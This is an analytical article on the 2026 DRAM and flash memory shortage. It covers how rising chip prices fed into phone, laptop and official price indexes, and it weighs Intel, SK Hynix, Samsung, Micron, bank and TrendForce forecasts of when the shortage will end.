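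For memory makers, even this record fall was a mild response to higher prices. IDC says phone makers' memory costs had risen about 350% since the previous year, to 4.5 times their old level. If memory caused the whole 22% fall, shipments dropped by about 1.6% for every 10% rise in the price of memory. The volume of memory sold for phones fell somewhat more than shipments, because some makers also put less memory in each phone. Because higher prices lost them so few sales, memory makers had little reason to cut prices.

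### From a chip price to a laptop price

In early 2025, the processor, memory and solid-state drive made up about 45% of the cost of the parts in a typical laptop then selling for $900. By the third quarter of 2026 their share had risen to 68%, according to TrendForce's *Improved CPU Supply Narrows 2026 Global Notebook Shipment Decline to 9.4%* (2026).

Evertiq's *Rising component costs could push notebook shipments lower in 2027* (2026) gives the 68% for "a mainstream notebook with a suggested retail price of USD 900" but omits that the price dates from early 2025. TrendForce estimates that a brand would need to charge about 80% more, or roughly $1,620, to keep its old gross margin on the same machine.

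The two percentages roughly fit together. If the parts cost 100 in early 2025, everything other than the processor, memory and drive cost 55. If the cost of those other parts hasn't changed and they are now only 32% of the total, the total must be:

55 ÷ 0.32 ≈ 172

So the parts cost at least 72% more, not far from TrendForce's 80%. Omdia puts memory and storage at nearly 40% of a PC's cost, up from about 15%. Together with TrendForce's figures, those shares suggest that memory and storage caused about three-quarters of the increase and processors the rest.

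How much of this shoppers pay depends on how much profit the maker and the shop give up. Suppose the parts of the $900 laptop originally cost $600, including $90 (15%) for memory and storage. If memory and storage prices quadruple, that $90 becomes $360 and the parts cost $870 in total. Memory and storage then make up 41% of the parts cost, close to Omdia's figure.

| Share of the extra $270 passed on | Laptop price | Price rise | Left after paying for parts |
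|---|---|---|---|
| None | $900 | 0% | $30 |
| Half | $1,035 | 15% | $165 |
| All | $1,170 | 30% | $300 |
| All, with the same percentage margin | $1,305 | 45% | $435 |

The money in the last column must also cover assembly, shipping, advertising and the shop, so a maker could not hold the price at $900 for long. TrendForce's 80% corresponds to the bottom row, with processor costs added. A maker that wanted only to keep the same profit in dollars could raise its price by much less.

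Actual increases have been well below 80%. IDC (2026) forecast in the spring that the average PC would sell for 18.3% more in 2026 than in 2025. That average is an imperfect measure of price changes, because it also rises when makers drop cheap models and falls when they put in less memory. Still, Omdia agrees that makers raised prices several times without covering their extra costs.

TrendForce found that stocks of parts and laptops bought earlier at lower prices were delaying the rest of the increase. In March, its *Rising Memory and CPU Prices Could Push Mainstream Notebook Prices Up* (2026) had estimated that laptop prices would need to rise by nearly 40% to preserve margins. By the third quarter the required rise had doubled, and the cheaper stock was running out. Laptop prices could therefore keep rising for a while even if memory prices stopped rising.

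Laptop prices have also become more sensitive to further increases in component prices. A 10% rise in the price of the processor, memory and drive added 4.5% to the total parts cost when they made up 45% of it, and adds 6.8% now that they make up 68%.

### Less memory, fewer models and dearer old ones

Laptop makers can avoid raising prices by putting less in each machine, as Dell did by selling an XPS 13 with half the storage at the old starting price. Phone makers have also changed how much memory and storage they offer and cut the number of versions of each phone, according to Omdia. PC makers were already struggling to maintain full product ranges by June, according to IDC's *PC Market Enters Volatile Territory as Memory Shortage Persists Through 2027* (2026).

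Electronics usually get cheaper after launch, but in 2026 some got more expensive. Windows Central's *PC shipments plunged in early 2026* (2026) reports that Microsoft's flagship Surface PCs now cost $500 more. Tom's Guide's *Global smartphone shipments plunge a record 22%* (2026) reports that Samsung raised prices on its existing Galaxy S26 phones and that Apple's iPhone 18 Pro models cost $100 more.

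Apple's decision to delay the basic iPhone 18 until 2027 is weaker evidence. Omdia describes it as a way to sell the iPhone 17 for longer and concentrate on expensive models before the holidays. Memory costs may have made that plan more attractive, but Omdia doesn't give them as the reason. The return of DDR4 desktop parts, such as the older gaming processor that AMD brought back in June, is more closely connected to memory prices, since these parts let people keep using memory they already own.

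### What the official price indexes recorded

US computer prices rose nearly 10% in the year to September 2026, after years of decline, according to The Korea Times' *US inflation runs hotter than expected as higher prices extend beyond gas* (2026). The figure comes from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' consumer price index, which tracks what households pay. The computer category also includes accessories such as printers and smart speakers, which use less memory than a laptop.

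Nearly all of that rise came after March. The index stood at 35.141 in September 2025 and fell to 33.730 in December, during the holiday sales, according to *Consumer Price Index for All Urban Consumers* (2026) in FRED, the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis's database. By March it was at 35.293 (FRED), only 0.4% above its September level. TrendForce estimates that contract prices for conventional DRAM almost tripled over those six months. Computer prices then rose about 9% between March and September, as the rise in contract prices slowed. A lag of roughly half a year fits TrendForce's account of makers using up cheaper stock.

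In October computer prices rose another 0.5%, smartphones 1.4% and televisions 3.3%, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Table 6. Consumer Price Index for All Urban Consumers (CPI-U)* (2026). The smartphone increase was the largest in one month since that series began. But the Bureau samples only some shops, and its standard errors are 0.64 points for computers and 0.77 for smartphones. The computer increase is therefore too small to distinguish from no change, and even the record smartphone increase is just under two standard errors.

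Yearly price changes for October 2026 are missing for most products because a government shutdown stopped the Bureau of Labor Statistics from collecting prices in October 2025, as its *Consumer Price Index* (2026) explains.

#### A laptop with less memory

A price index is supposed to compare like with like, so statisticians adjust for changes in quality. If a laptop gets more memory and its price stays the same, they count that as a price cut. This is one reason official computer prices fell for so long even when laptops in shops cost about the same from year to year. Selling a laptop with less memory at the same price raises the index.

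The size of the adjustment depends on what the missing memory is worth, which is hard to settle when its price has multiplied. Take a laptop that cost $800 with 16GB before the surge and costs $800 with 8GB now. Suppose 8GB of memory was worth $25 then and $170 now, October's contract price for an 8GB DDR4 laptop module. One can compare the 8GB laptop with what it would have cost before:

800 ÷ (800 − 25) ≈ 1.03

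Or one can compare the 16GB laptop with what it would cost now:

(800 + 170) ÷ 800 ≈ 1.21

The laptop's listed price hasn't changed, but its effective price has risen 3% for someone who needs only 8GB and 21% for someone who needs 16GB. Both calculations are reasonable, so an official figure near 10% can't measure how much more a suitable laptop costs each buyer.

#### South Korea's export prices

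The Bank of Korea measures memory prices closer to the factory. *10월 수출물량 43.9% 급증…반도체 호조에 증가율 역대 최대* (박, 2026) reports that the bank's export price for DRAM rose 5.5% in October 2026, close to the 5.8% rise in DRAMeXchange's contract price for the 8Gb DDR4 chip. *10월 ICT 수출 202% 폭증한 703억달러 '역대 최대'…반도체가 80% 차지* (김) reports that the South Korean ministries published a DRAM price of $27.50 for October. This is the same as DRAMeXchange's figure, so it adds no independent support.

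A stronger won can hide a price rise in this index, because the Bank's main figures are in won and exporters sell mostly in dollars and other foreign currencies. In September the dollar fell 3.4% against the won, and South Korean export prices fell 0.8% in won but rose 2.6% in contract currencies, according to *9월 수출물량 16년 8개월 만에 최대 증가…유가 급등에 수입물가 반등* (박, 2026). Prices in the group that includes chips fell 1.8% in won. If its contracts were all in dollars, the dollar price rose about 1.7%.

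Semiconductor export prices were 182.0% higher than a year earlier in September and 159.8% higher in October (HeadTopics' *한국은행, 10월 수입물가 1.8% 하락·수출물가 반등 발표*). October's increase was smaller because memory prices had started to jump in October 2025, which raised the base for comparison, so it doesn't mean that chips got cheaper that month. Export prices in October were about 2.6 times as high as a year earlier, compared with 3.9 times for the 8Gb DDR4 chip. The official category includes many chips other than ordinary DRAM, and the export prices should also reflect long-term agreements that the DRAMeXchange survey misses.

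### How much this adds to inflation

The direct effect on US inflation is small, because households spend little of their money on computers. The Bureau gives computers and their accessories a weight of 0.322% in the index. A 10% price rise therefore adds:

0.322% × 10% ≈ 0.03 percentage points

The former Federal Reserve economist Riccardo Trezzi estimated inflation at 3.7% in September, so computers account for less than a hundredth of it. Computers, software and telephone equipment together make up 0.752% of the index by weight, so a 10% rise in all their prices would add less than 0.08 percentage points. In October, petrol added six times as much to the monthly increase as computers, telephone equipment and televisions combined.

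This calculation leaves out indirect effects. Businesses buy computers and servers too, and may raise their own prices to cover the cost. The AI boom also affects inflation in ways unrelated to memory. The Korea Times reports that AI investment has made electricity, among other things, more expensive. Electricity has about eight times the weight of computers in the US index.

In South Korea the AI boom also raises company earnings and investment, since the country sells so much of the world's memory. The Bank of Korea's governor, Shin Hyun Song, has said that the boom and the war in the Middle East are adding to inflation, according to The Straits Times' *South Korea’s export boom stays strong ahead of central bank rate decision* (2026). Shin was talking about AI as a whole, so the remark doesn't show how much of the inflation comes from expensive memory.

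### Why weak sales didn't bring contract prices down

Falling device sales would normally push memory prices down. From the summer on, contract prices rose more slowly but did not fall, because data centers bought the memory that PC and phone buyers went without.

That memory was a fairly small part of the total. Suppose each of the 72 million missing phones would have had 8GB and each of the 15.8 million missing PCs 16GB. In gigabits, that comes to:

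(72 million × 64) + (15.8 million × 128) ≈ 6.6 billion

The industry sold about 105 billion gigabits of DRAM in the quarter, based on Counterpoint's figures for revenue and average price. The record drop in phone sales and the 20% drop in PC sales therefore freed only about 6% of that supply, but that was several times the 1–2% shortfall TrendForce estimated for 2026. Without those lost sales, the shortage would have been much worse.

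South Korea's memory exports reached $50.1 billion in October, up 360% from a year earlier, 김 reports, and the ministries credited AI. Chip exports to the United States rose 734%. The timing of the Chuseok holiday, which fell in October in 2025 and in September in 2026, somewhat inflates the yearly comparison, but a few extra working days can't explain increases of that size.

Like PC makers, some phone makers prepared for tighter supply in 2027 despite poor sales. IDC reports that they raised their production plans. Part of the demand that supported contract prices in the autumn was therefore for devices that did not yet have buyers.

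## Forecasts: how long the shortage is expected to last

In the most widely repeated forecast of October 2026, Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, reportedly said the shortage would last another two to three years. He spoke at a DBS bank conference in Singapore on October 12. His remark was about AI hardware, but TechRadar put it in the same headline as the 24% rise in DDR4 prices, so readers could easily take it as a forecast for the memory in their own PCs.

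Accounts of the event disagree about who said what. Lip-Bu Tan was there with Hock Tan, the chief executive of the chip designer Broadcom. The moderator, Tan Su Shan, who runs DBS, asked whether the world was "overbuilding" AI. The Straits Times' *AI set to continue growing* quotes Hock Tan as answering that the boom would "probably continue till 2029 and probably into 2030". It quotes Lip-Bu Tan on returns on investment and the lack of engineers, but not on how long any shortage would last.

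Lianhe Zaobao's *英特尔与博通高管：AI算力供应瓶颈短期难解* opens with an unattributed forecast of a two- to three-year shortage of computing infrastructure and attributes the longer forecast to Hock Tan. In *Intel and Broadcom chiefs*, Chen reports that Hock Tan predicted at least two more years of shortage, while Lip-Bu Tan only named memory, the supply chain and power as constraints. UDN's *陳立武：算力短缺將延續至2029年 AI 帶來的影響超越網際網路* instead reports that Lip-Bu Tan said computing power could be short until 2029.

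Intel CEO Lip-Bu Tan may well have said that the AI hardware shortage will last another two to three years. Giannotti (2026), in *CEO da Intel cobra setor de IA e faz nova previsão*, and ITHome's *英特尔 CEO 陈立武：未来两到三年 AI 硬件将持续短缺* both attribute that figure to him, though not in a direct quotation. Giannotti lists memory, silicon and packaging as the main constraints, while ITHome mentions memory prices only as background. TechRadar took the remark from Wccftech, which had found it in a post on X, and wrote that Tan was "primarily referring to memory", which neither Singapore newspaper reports.

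The difference matters because AI hardware can stay scarce after the memory shortage ends. An AI data center also needs processors, packaging capacity, land and electricity. If a lack of power stops a company from installing servers, it orders less memory, which leaves more for PCs. Hock Tan said at the same event that Broadcom was overcoming its memory shortages and that capital would be the biggest constraint, according to Yong's *Broadcom CEO says biggest hurdle in AI-fuelled tech growth is capital*.

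### What Tan had said about memory

Lip-Bu Tan had made two clearer statements about memory earlier in the year. On February 3 he told a conference held by the network-equipment company Cisco that there was "no relief until 2028", as Bass reported in *Intel CEO says no memory shortage relief until 2028*. He was repeating the memory makers' own forecast. Mint's *Intel CEO Lip-Bu Tan reveals the biggest challenge* quotes him at greater length, saying that there were only three key players in memory, that he talked to two of them very frequently, and that they had told him this.

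Intel CEO Lip-Bu Tan said at an AI infrastructure conference in California on September 15 that the shortage would get worse in 2027 and that memory prices had gone up "five, six, seven times" (황, 2026, *립부 탄 인텔 CEO "내년 메모리 품귀 더 심해진다"*). The lower end of that range fits the contract price of DDR5, which had risen 5.5-fold in 11 months.

The three statements are compatible. Two to three years from October 2026 means late 2028 or 2029, somewhat later than "2028", but in October Tan was talking about AI hardware as a whole, so the later date is weak evidence that he had become more pessimistic about memory.

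Intel doesn't profit directly from expensive memory, so Tan has less of a stake in the shortage than the memory makers do. But he can use it to explain disappointing forecasts. *Intel’s CEO Is ‘Disappointed’ It Couldn’t Meet ‘Strong’ CPU Demand* (Martin, 2026) reports that when Intel's forecast for the last quarter of 2026 disappointed investors on October 29, Tan cited supply shortages and the "resulting softness in PC demand". PC shipments had fallen by about a fifth, so his explanation is at least partly right.

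### The memory makers

SK Hynix gives the longest forecast, saying in October that demand would exceed supply through 2030. According to Evertiq's *SK hynix expects memory shortage to last through 2030* (2026), the company's reasons are that the most advanced production processes are difficult and new factories take a long time to build. It expects AI for businesses and consumers to drive demand at first, and robots and self-driving cars later. The demand from robots and self-driving cars is the most speculative part, because hardly any of them exist yet.

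Chey Tae-won, the chairman of SK Hynix's parent group, had already given the 2030 date in March, when he said that adding wafers would take "at least four to five years" and that he expected a wafer shortage of more than 20% (reported in CNA's *SK Group chairman says wafer shortage to last until 2030*). SK Hynix's chief executive, Kwak Noh-Jung, repeated the date in August. JRJ's *SK海力士CEO：内存芯片短缺将持续至2030年* (2026) reports that he saw no sign of oversupply and thought the next downturn would be a slow decline in demand, or even a levelling off, unlike the slumps of past decades.

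Samsung expects the market to stay tight through 2028. It cites rising construction costs, longer waits for equipment, and future generations of HBM, whose larger chips and extra production steps will reduce the output of each wafer, according to UDN's *三星上季獲利低於預期 股東回饋細節延至明年1月底公布*. Micron said at the end of September that supply would be tighter in both 2027 and 2028 than in 2026, and that it couldn't yet see when supply would catch up, according to UDN's *美光：2027、2028年記憶體更缺 客戶長約卡位、銅鑼廠明年出貨*. Micron added that each new production process now increases memory per wafer by less than the last one did.

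All three companies benefit when people believe these forecasts. A customer who expects five years of shortage is more willing to sign a five-year contract at a high price, and investors pay more for the shares. Samsung's shares fell as much as 6.2% on the morning after SK Hynix gave its forecast. An analyst at the research firm Morningstar attributed the fall to Samsung's less bullish view of how long the shortage would last, according to Khaleej Times' *Samsung sees AI chip shortage worsening, keeps investors in suspense on returns* (2026). Other analysts in the same article blamed Samsung's postponement of a decision on dividends and buybacks, which had disappointed shareholders. Still, the coverage gives chief executives reason to think that a shorter forecast can lower their share price.

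The makers' spending is better evidence of what they believe. According to Asianet Newsable's *MU Stock Drops After Hours*, Micron's net capital spending was $27.37 billion in its 2026 financial year, and it plans to spend about $25 billion in the first half of the next one, nearly twice the pace. Most of the increase over its earlier plans will go to construction, mainly to speed up clean-room space that opens in late 2028 or later. Micron would be unlikely to pay for that space if it expected a glut in 2028. Samsung raised its chip division's capital spending by 62% in 2026 and plans another sharp increase.

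Even sincere forecasts can be wrong, though. Memory companies said in 2022 that their discipline would moderate the industry's boom-and-bust cycle, and a severe glut began within a year. If all three now build for a shortage that lasts to 2028 or 2030, their new factories will help end it sooner. SK Hynix has said it will be flexible about the size and timing of its investment.

The longest forecast did not convince investors. Ganglani (2026) reports in *The memory shortage will last until 2030, SK Hynix says* that SK Hynix's shares rose 10.9% on the day of its results but were still just over 50% below their mid-year peak. They had fallen because investors feared that AI spending would slow.

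### Banks, and the size of the gap

In an October note, Barclays forecast that Micron's supply would remain constrained through 2028. TechRadar took this to mean two more years of trouble for memory buyers in general. That is a reasonable guess, since Micron sells about a fifth of the world's DRAM, but the forecast covered only Micron.

Banks that follow Micron's shares were also optimistic about how long its high profits would last. Morgan Stanley's analyst thought some investors still underestimated how long the cycle would last, according to Asianet Newsable's *Micron CEO Says ‘We Cannot Fulfill The Demand’*. These analysts rely heavily on what Micron tells them, so their agreement with the company adds little evidence.

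Citi's forecast is more specific, with the DRAM deficit peaking at 13.9% in late 2027. It is hard to compare with other estimates because people measure the gap differently. Chey spoke of a wafer shortfall of more than 20%. Business Standard's *Samsung warns RAM supply-demand gap will widen even further in 2027* cites a Nikkei Asia report that DRAM output might meet only about 60% of demand. In July, TrendForce estimated a shortfall of 1–2% for 2026.

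Much of the disagreement may be about price. Nobody can buy memory that doesn't exist, so a deficit has to mean the memory that people would have bought at some price but couldn't get. At the old, low price that amount is large. At the current price it is small, because many buyers have given up. Suppose again that each 10% rise in price leads people to buy 1% less. Conventional DRAM prices rose about 5.3-fold over the year to the third quarter of 2026, which is 17.5 such steps:

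0.99^17.5 ≈ 0.84

Buyers would then buy 16% less than they would have at the old price. The same market could be 1–2% short at today's prices and more than 15% short at last year's, so a large deficit does not by itself mean that prices will keep rising.

### TrendForce's two scenarios

TrendForce's forecast of November 27, 2026 is the most useful one because it includes both prices and assumptions. TrendForce doesn't make memory, and it sells research to both memory makers and buyers, so the direction of any bias is less obvious. The table is based on UDN's *DRAM漲價潮恐反轉！集邦：2028年轉跌 悲觀情境提前至2027年底*.

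| | Base scenario | Pessimistic scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Growth in server shipments | Slows in 2028 | Slows in 2027 |
| Server makers | No further round of cuts | Cut purchases again, and the whole supply chain runs down its stock |
| Neoclouds | May get less financing from NVIDIA | Cut investment, and some merge |
| US export controls | The rules recently announced | Stricter and broader rules |
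| Contract prices of conventional DRAM | Rise more slowly in 2027, perhaps level in the second half, fall from the first quarter of 2028 | Fall from the fourth quarter of 2027, and faster in 2028 |

Neoclouds are newer companies that rent out AI computing and often rely on borrowed money. NVIDIA helps finance some of them, so a change in its policy could reduce orders for servers and the DRAM inside them. The export rules limit the supply of advanced AI chips to data centers that sell large amounts of computing to Chinese companies. In both scenarios, PC and phone makers can't afford much higher prices. In the base scenario, North American cloud providers also buy most of the server memory that Chinese providers no longer want, and data-center construction in the United States faces more cautious policy and a lack of electricity by 2028.

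TrendForce expects DRAM output to grow substantially from 2026 through 2028. In its forecast, this added supply and slower growth in server shipments are enough to lower prices, even without a collapse in AI spending.

TrendForce's two scenarios are only one quarter apart, and it published no optimistic one. Neither has prices still rising in 2028, so even the base case is hard to reconcile with the makers' forecasts for that year. UDN's headline, *需求能見度低、供應鏈轉趨保守 集邦估DRAM合約價明年Q4反轉向下*, gives the fall in late 2027 as TrendForce's estimate, although it is clearly the pessimistic case in the article itself.

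Nine days earlier TrendForce had put numbers on the slowdown at an event in Seoul. According to EconoTimes' *TrendForce Sees DRAM Price Growth Slowing After 2026 Fourth Quarter* (2026), it expected conventional DRAM prices to rise 5–10% in the first quarter of 2027, 3–8% in the second and 0–5% in each of the last two. At the midpoints that comes to:

1.075 × 1.055 × 1.025 × 1.025 ≈ 1.19

Prices would end 2027 about 19% above their level in the last quarter of 2026. Counterpoint Research similarly expects smaller increases through the first quarter and stable prices from around midyear.

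Forecasts that compare yearly averages give much larger increases. On the same path, the average price in 2027 would be about 45% higher than in 2026, because memory was still fairly cheap in early 2026. If KB Securities' forecast of a 40% rise in DRAM prices for 2027 compares yearly averages, it may describe almost the same market as TrendForce's. In that case, it would not mean that a module will cost 40% more at Christmas 2027 than at Christmas 2026.

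Even if prices start falling in 2028, they would take years to return to their old level. Based on the midpoints of TrendForce's estimates, conventional DRAM would cost about seven times as much at the end of 2027 as in the third quarter of 2025. Returning to the 2025 price would then take more than four and a half years if prices fell 10% a quarter, or a little over two years if they fell 20% a quarter. Memory prices have fallen as fast as 20% a quarter in past gluts, but the price floors and purchase commitments in long-term agreements could slow the next decline.

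Flash shows what TrendForce's turn might look like. Chinese cloud providers cut their orders for data-center drives as well as for server DRAM, but in flash the cuts were larger than the extra orders from North America, according to 권 (2026), in *삼성·SK, 내년 낸드값 하락 전망…D램 상승 폭도 줄어*. TrendForce expects contract prices to fall across all flash products from the second quarter of 2027, while output grows 25–30% over the year. It still expects flash revenue to rise 29%:

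1.29 ÷ 1.275 ≈ 1.01

The average price for 2027 would thus be about the same as for 2026, even though prices would fall for most of the year. Something similar could happen to DRAM a year later, and the makers could keep reporting very large revenue well after prices start to drop.

### How earlier forecasts turned out

For about a year, almost everyone underestimated the surge. TrendForce's first forecasts for conventional DRAM prices were far too low for both the last quarter of 2025 and the first quarter of 2026. The midpoints of those forecasts compound to a 74% rise over the two quarters, but prices rose 188%.

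Other forecasters made the same mistake. DBS (2026) lists successive forecasts by the research firm Gartner for worldwide chip revenue in 2026, which rose from $910 billion in September 2025 to $1,052 billion in December and $1,320 billion in March, up 45% in six months. The forecasts cover all chips, but DBS notes that memory had the sharpest revisions. Gartner also predicted in February that DRAM and solid-state drive prices combined would rise 130% by the end of 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *SK Group chairman says memory chip shortage will last until 2030*. Going by TrendForce's midpoints, conventional DRAM contract prices had already risen about 260% between late 2025 and the third quarter of 2026. Drive prices rose less, but the combined increase had probably still exceeded 130%.

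The expected end of the shortage also kept getting later. In October 2025, The Japan News' *Samsung Expects Best Profit since 2022* (2025) reported that analysts expected the shortage to continue into 2026. By spring 2026, Nikkei Asia put its end at around 2027. By the autumn, the common forecast was 2028 or later.

The shortage outlasted earlier forecasts, but it may not outlast the current ones, because recent forecasts have started to prove too high. TrendForce had to lower its forecast for flash prices in late 2026, and on November 25 it also cut its 2027 revenue forecasts for both DRAM and flash, citing weaker Chinese orders. The new DRAM forecast is still $1.15 trillion, 69% more than in 2026.

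Samsung and Micron are also no longer beating analysts' forecasts by wide margins. Samsung's operating profit for the third quarter of 2025 was about 20% above what analysts expected. A year later, its chip division earned slightly less than the 107.3 trillion won they had forecast. Micron's earnings per share and guidance had both exceeded forecasts by 20% to 40% in each of the previous three quarters. In its latest quarter, earnings per share exceeded them by 5% and guidance by 6%.

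Chip makers have also been too optimistic. In July and again in the autumn of 2026, they asked for bigger price increases than TrendForce expected PC makers to accept.

Forecasters probably lag behind the market. They guessed too low while price growth was accelerating, and they may guess too high now that it is slowing. Their errors in 2025 were about how far prices would move within a few months. Predicting when a boom will end is harder. Of those in the current debate, only the chipmakers have been tested on that, and their confidence in 2022 is a reason to doubt their forecasts now.

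### Factories and spending to watch

Willy Shih, a professor at Harvard Business School, expects new supply to end the boom, as it ended earlier ones. The dates below come from the companies' plans or press reports of them.

| Expected date | Plant | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2026 | SK Hynix, M15X at full capacity | HBM4 |
| Early 2027 | Micron, Singapore | HBM packaging |
| Mid-2027 | Micron, Tongluo in Taiwan | First sizeable shipments |
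| Mid-2027 | Micron, Boise | First DRAM wafers |
| 2027 | SK Hynix, first phase of Yongin | Full-scale operation |
| 2027 | CXMT, Shanghai | DRAM in volume |
| End of 2027 | SK Hynix, Cheongju | HBM packaging and testing |
| By 2028 | Samsung, P5 at Pyeongtaek | DRAM |
| 2028 at the earliest | Micron, Hiroshima | HBM |
| Late 2028 | Micron, second Idaho factory | DRAM |
| 2030 | Micron, New York | DRAM |

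The listed plants will add less supply than their number suggests. Packaging plants stack and test chips but don't make new DRAM wafers. New HBM lines will help PC buyers only if they let makers keep older lines on DDR5. Micron says a new factory usually takes several quarters to build up its output, so the plants that open in mid-2027 will have most of their effect in 2028. That fits TrendForce's forecast of when prices will fall, though more delays like the one at Boise could push that date back.

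Small differences in growth decide whether this supply is too much or too little. Suppose that demand is 100 units and supply is 98.5, close to TrendForce's estimate for 2026, and that supply grows 20% the next year:

98.5 × 1.20 = 118.2

If demand grows 25%, to 125, the market is more than 5% short, but if it grows 15%, to 115, there is a surplus of almost 3%. Forecasters who agree about every factory on the list can therefore disagree by years about when the shortage will end.

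Demand is harder to predict than supply because it depends on a few companies' budgets. The large cloud providers usually announce their spending plans for the year with their results in late January and early February. Samsung expects AI infrastructure spending to reach a record in 2027, but investors have begun to worry about how the companies will pay for it. Khaleej Times reports that Alphabet, Google's parent company, was using up cash much faster. According to Ganglani, the Bank of Korea estimated in October that South Korea's exports could be as much as $100 billion lower than earlier forecasts if the big American technology companies cut back.

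According to Lianhe Zaobao, Hock Tan said that demand for computing would keep growing exponentially for five years if businesses adopted the newest AI models quickly. He said the trend could slow if they didn't, or if the models stopped improving so fast.

Contract prices will be the first test of these forecasts. TrendForce forecasts a rise of 5–10% in the first quarter of 2027, and many PC makers settle their prices for the quarter in January. A rise well below 5% would suggest that the slowdown seen in November is happening faster than in TrendForce's base scenario. A rise of 15% or more would support the memory makers' forecasts. After that, the most informative signs will be whether North American cloud providers keep buying the memory that others give up, and whether unsold stock builds up at the memory makers as the plants due in mid-2027 start shipping.

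The forecasts for 2030 will be harder to test. SK Hynix predicts that demand will exceed supply but doesn't say at what price, so it could claim there is a shortage even while prices are falling. That claim would be hard to believe, though, if contract prices fell for several quarters in 2028 while the makers' inventories grew.
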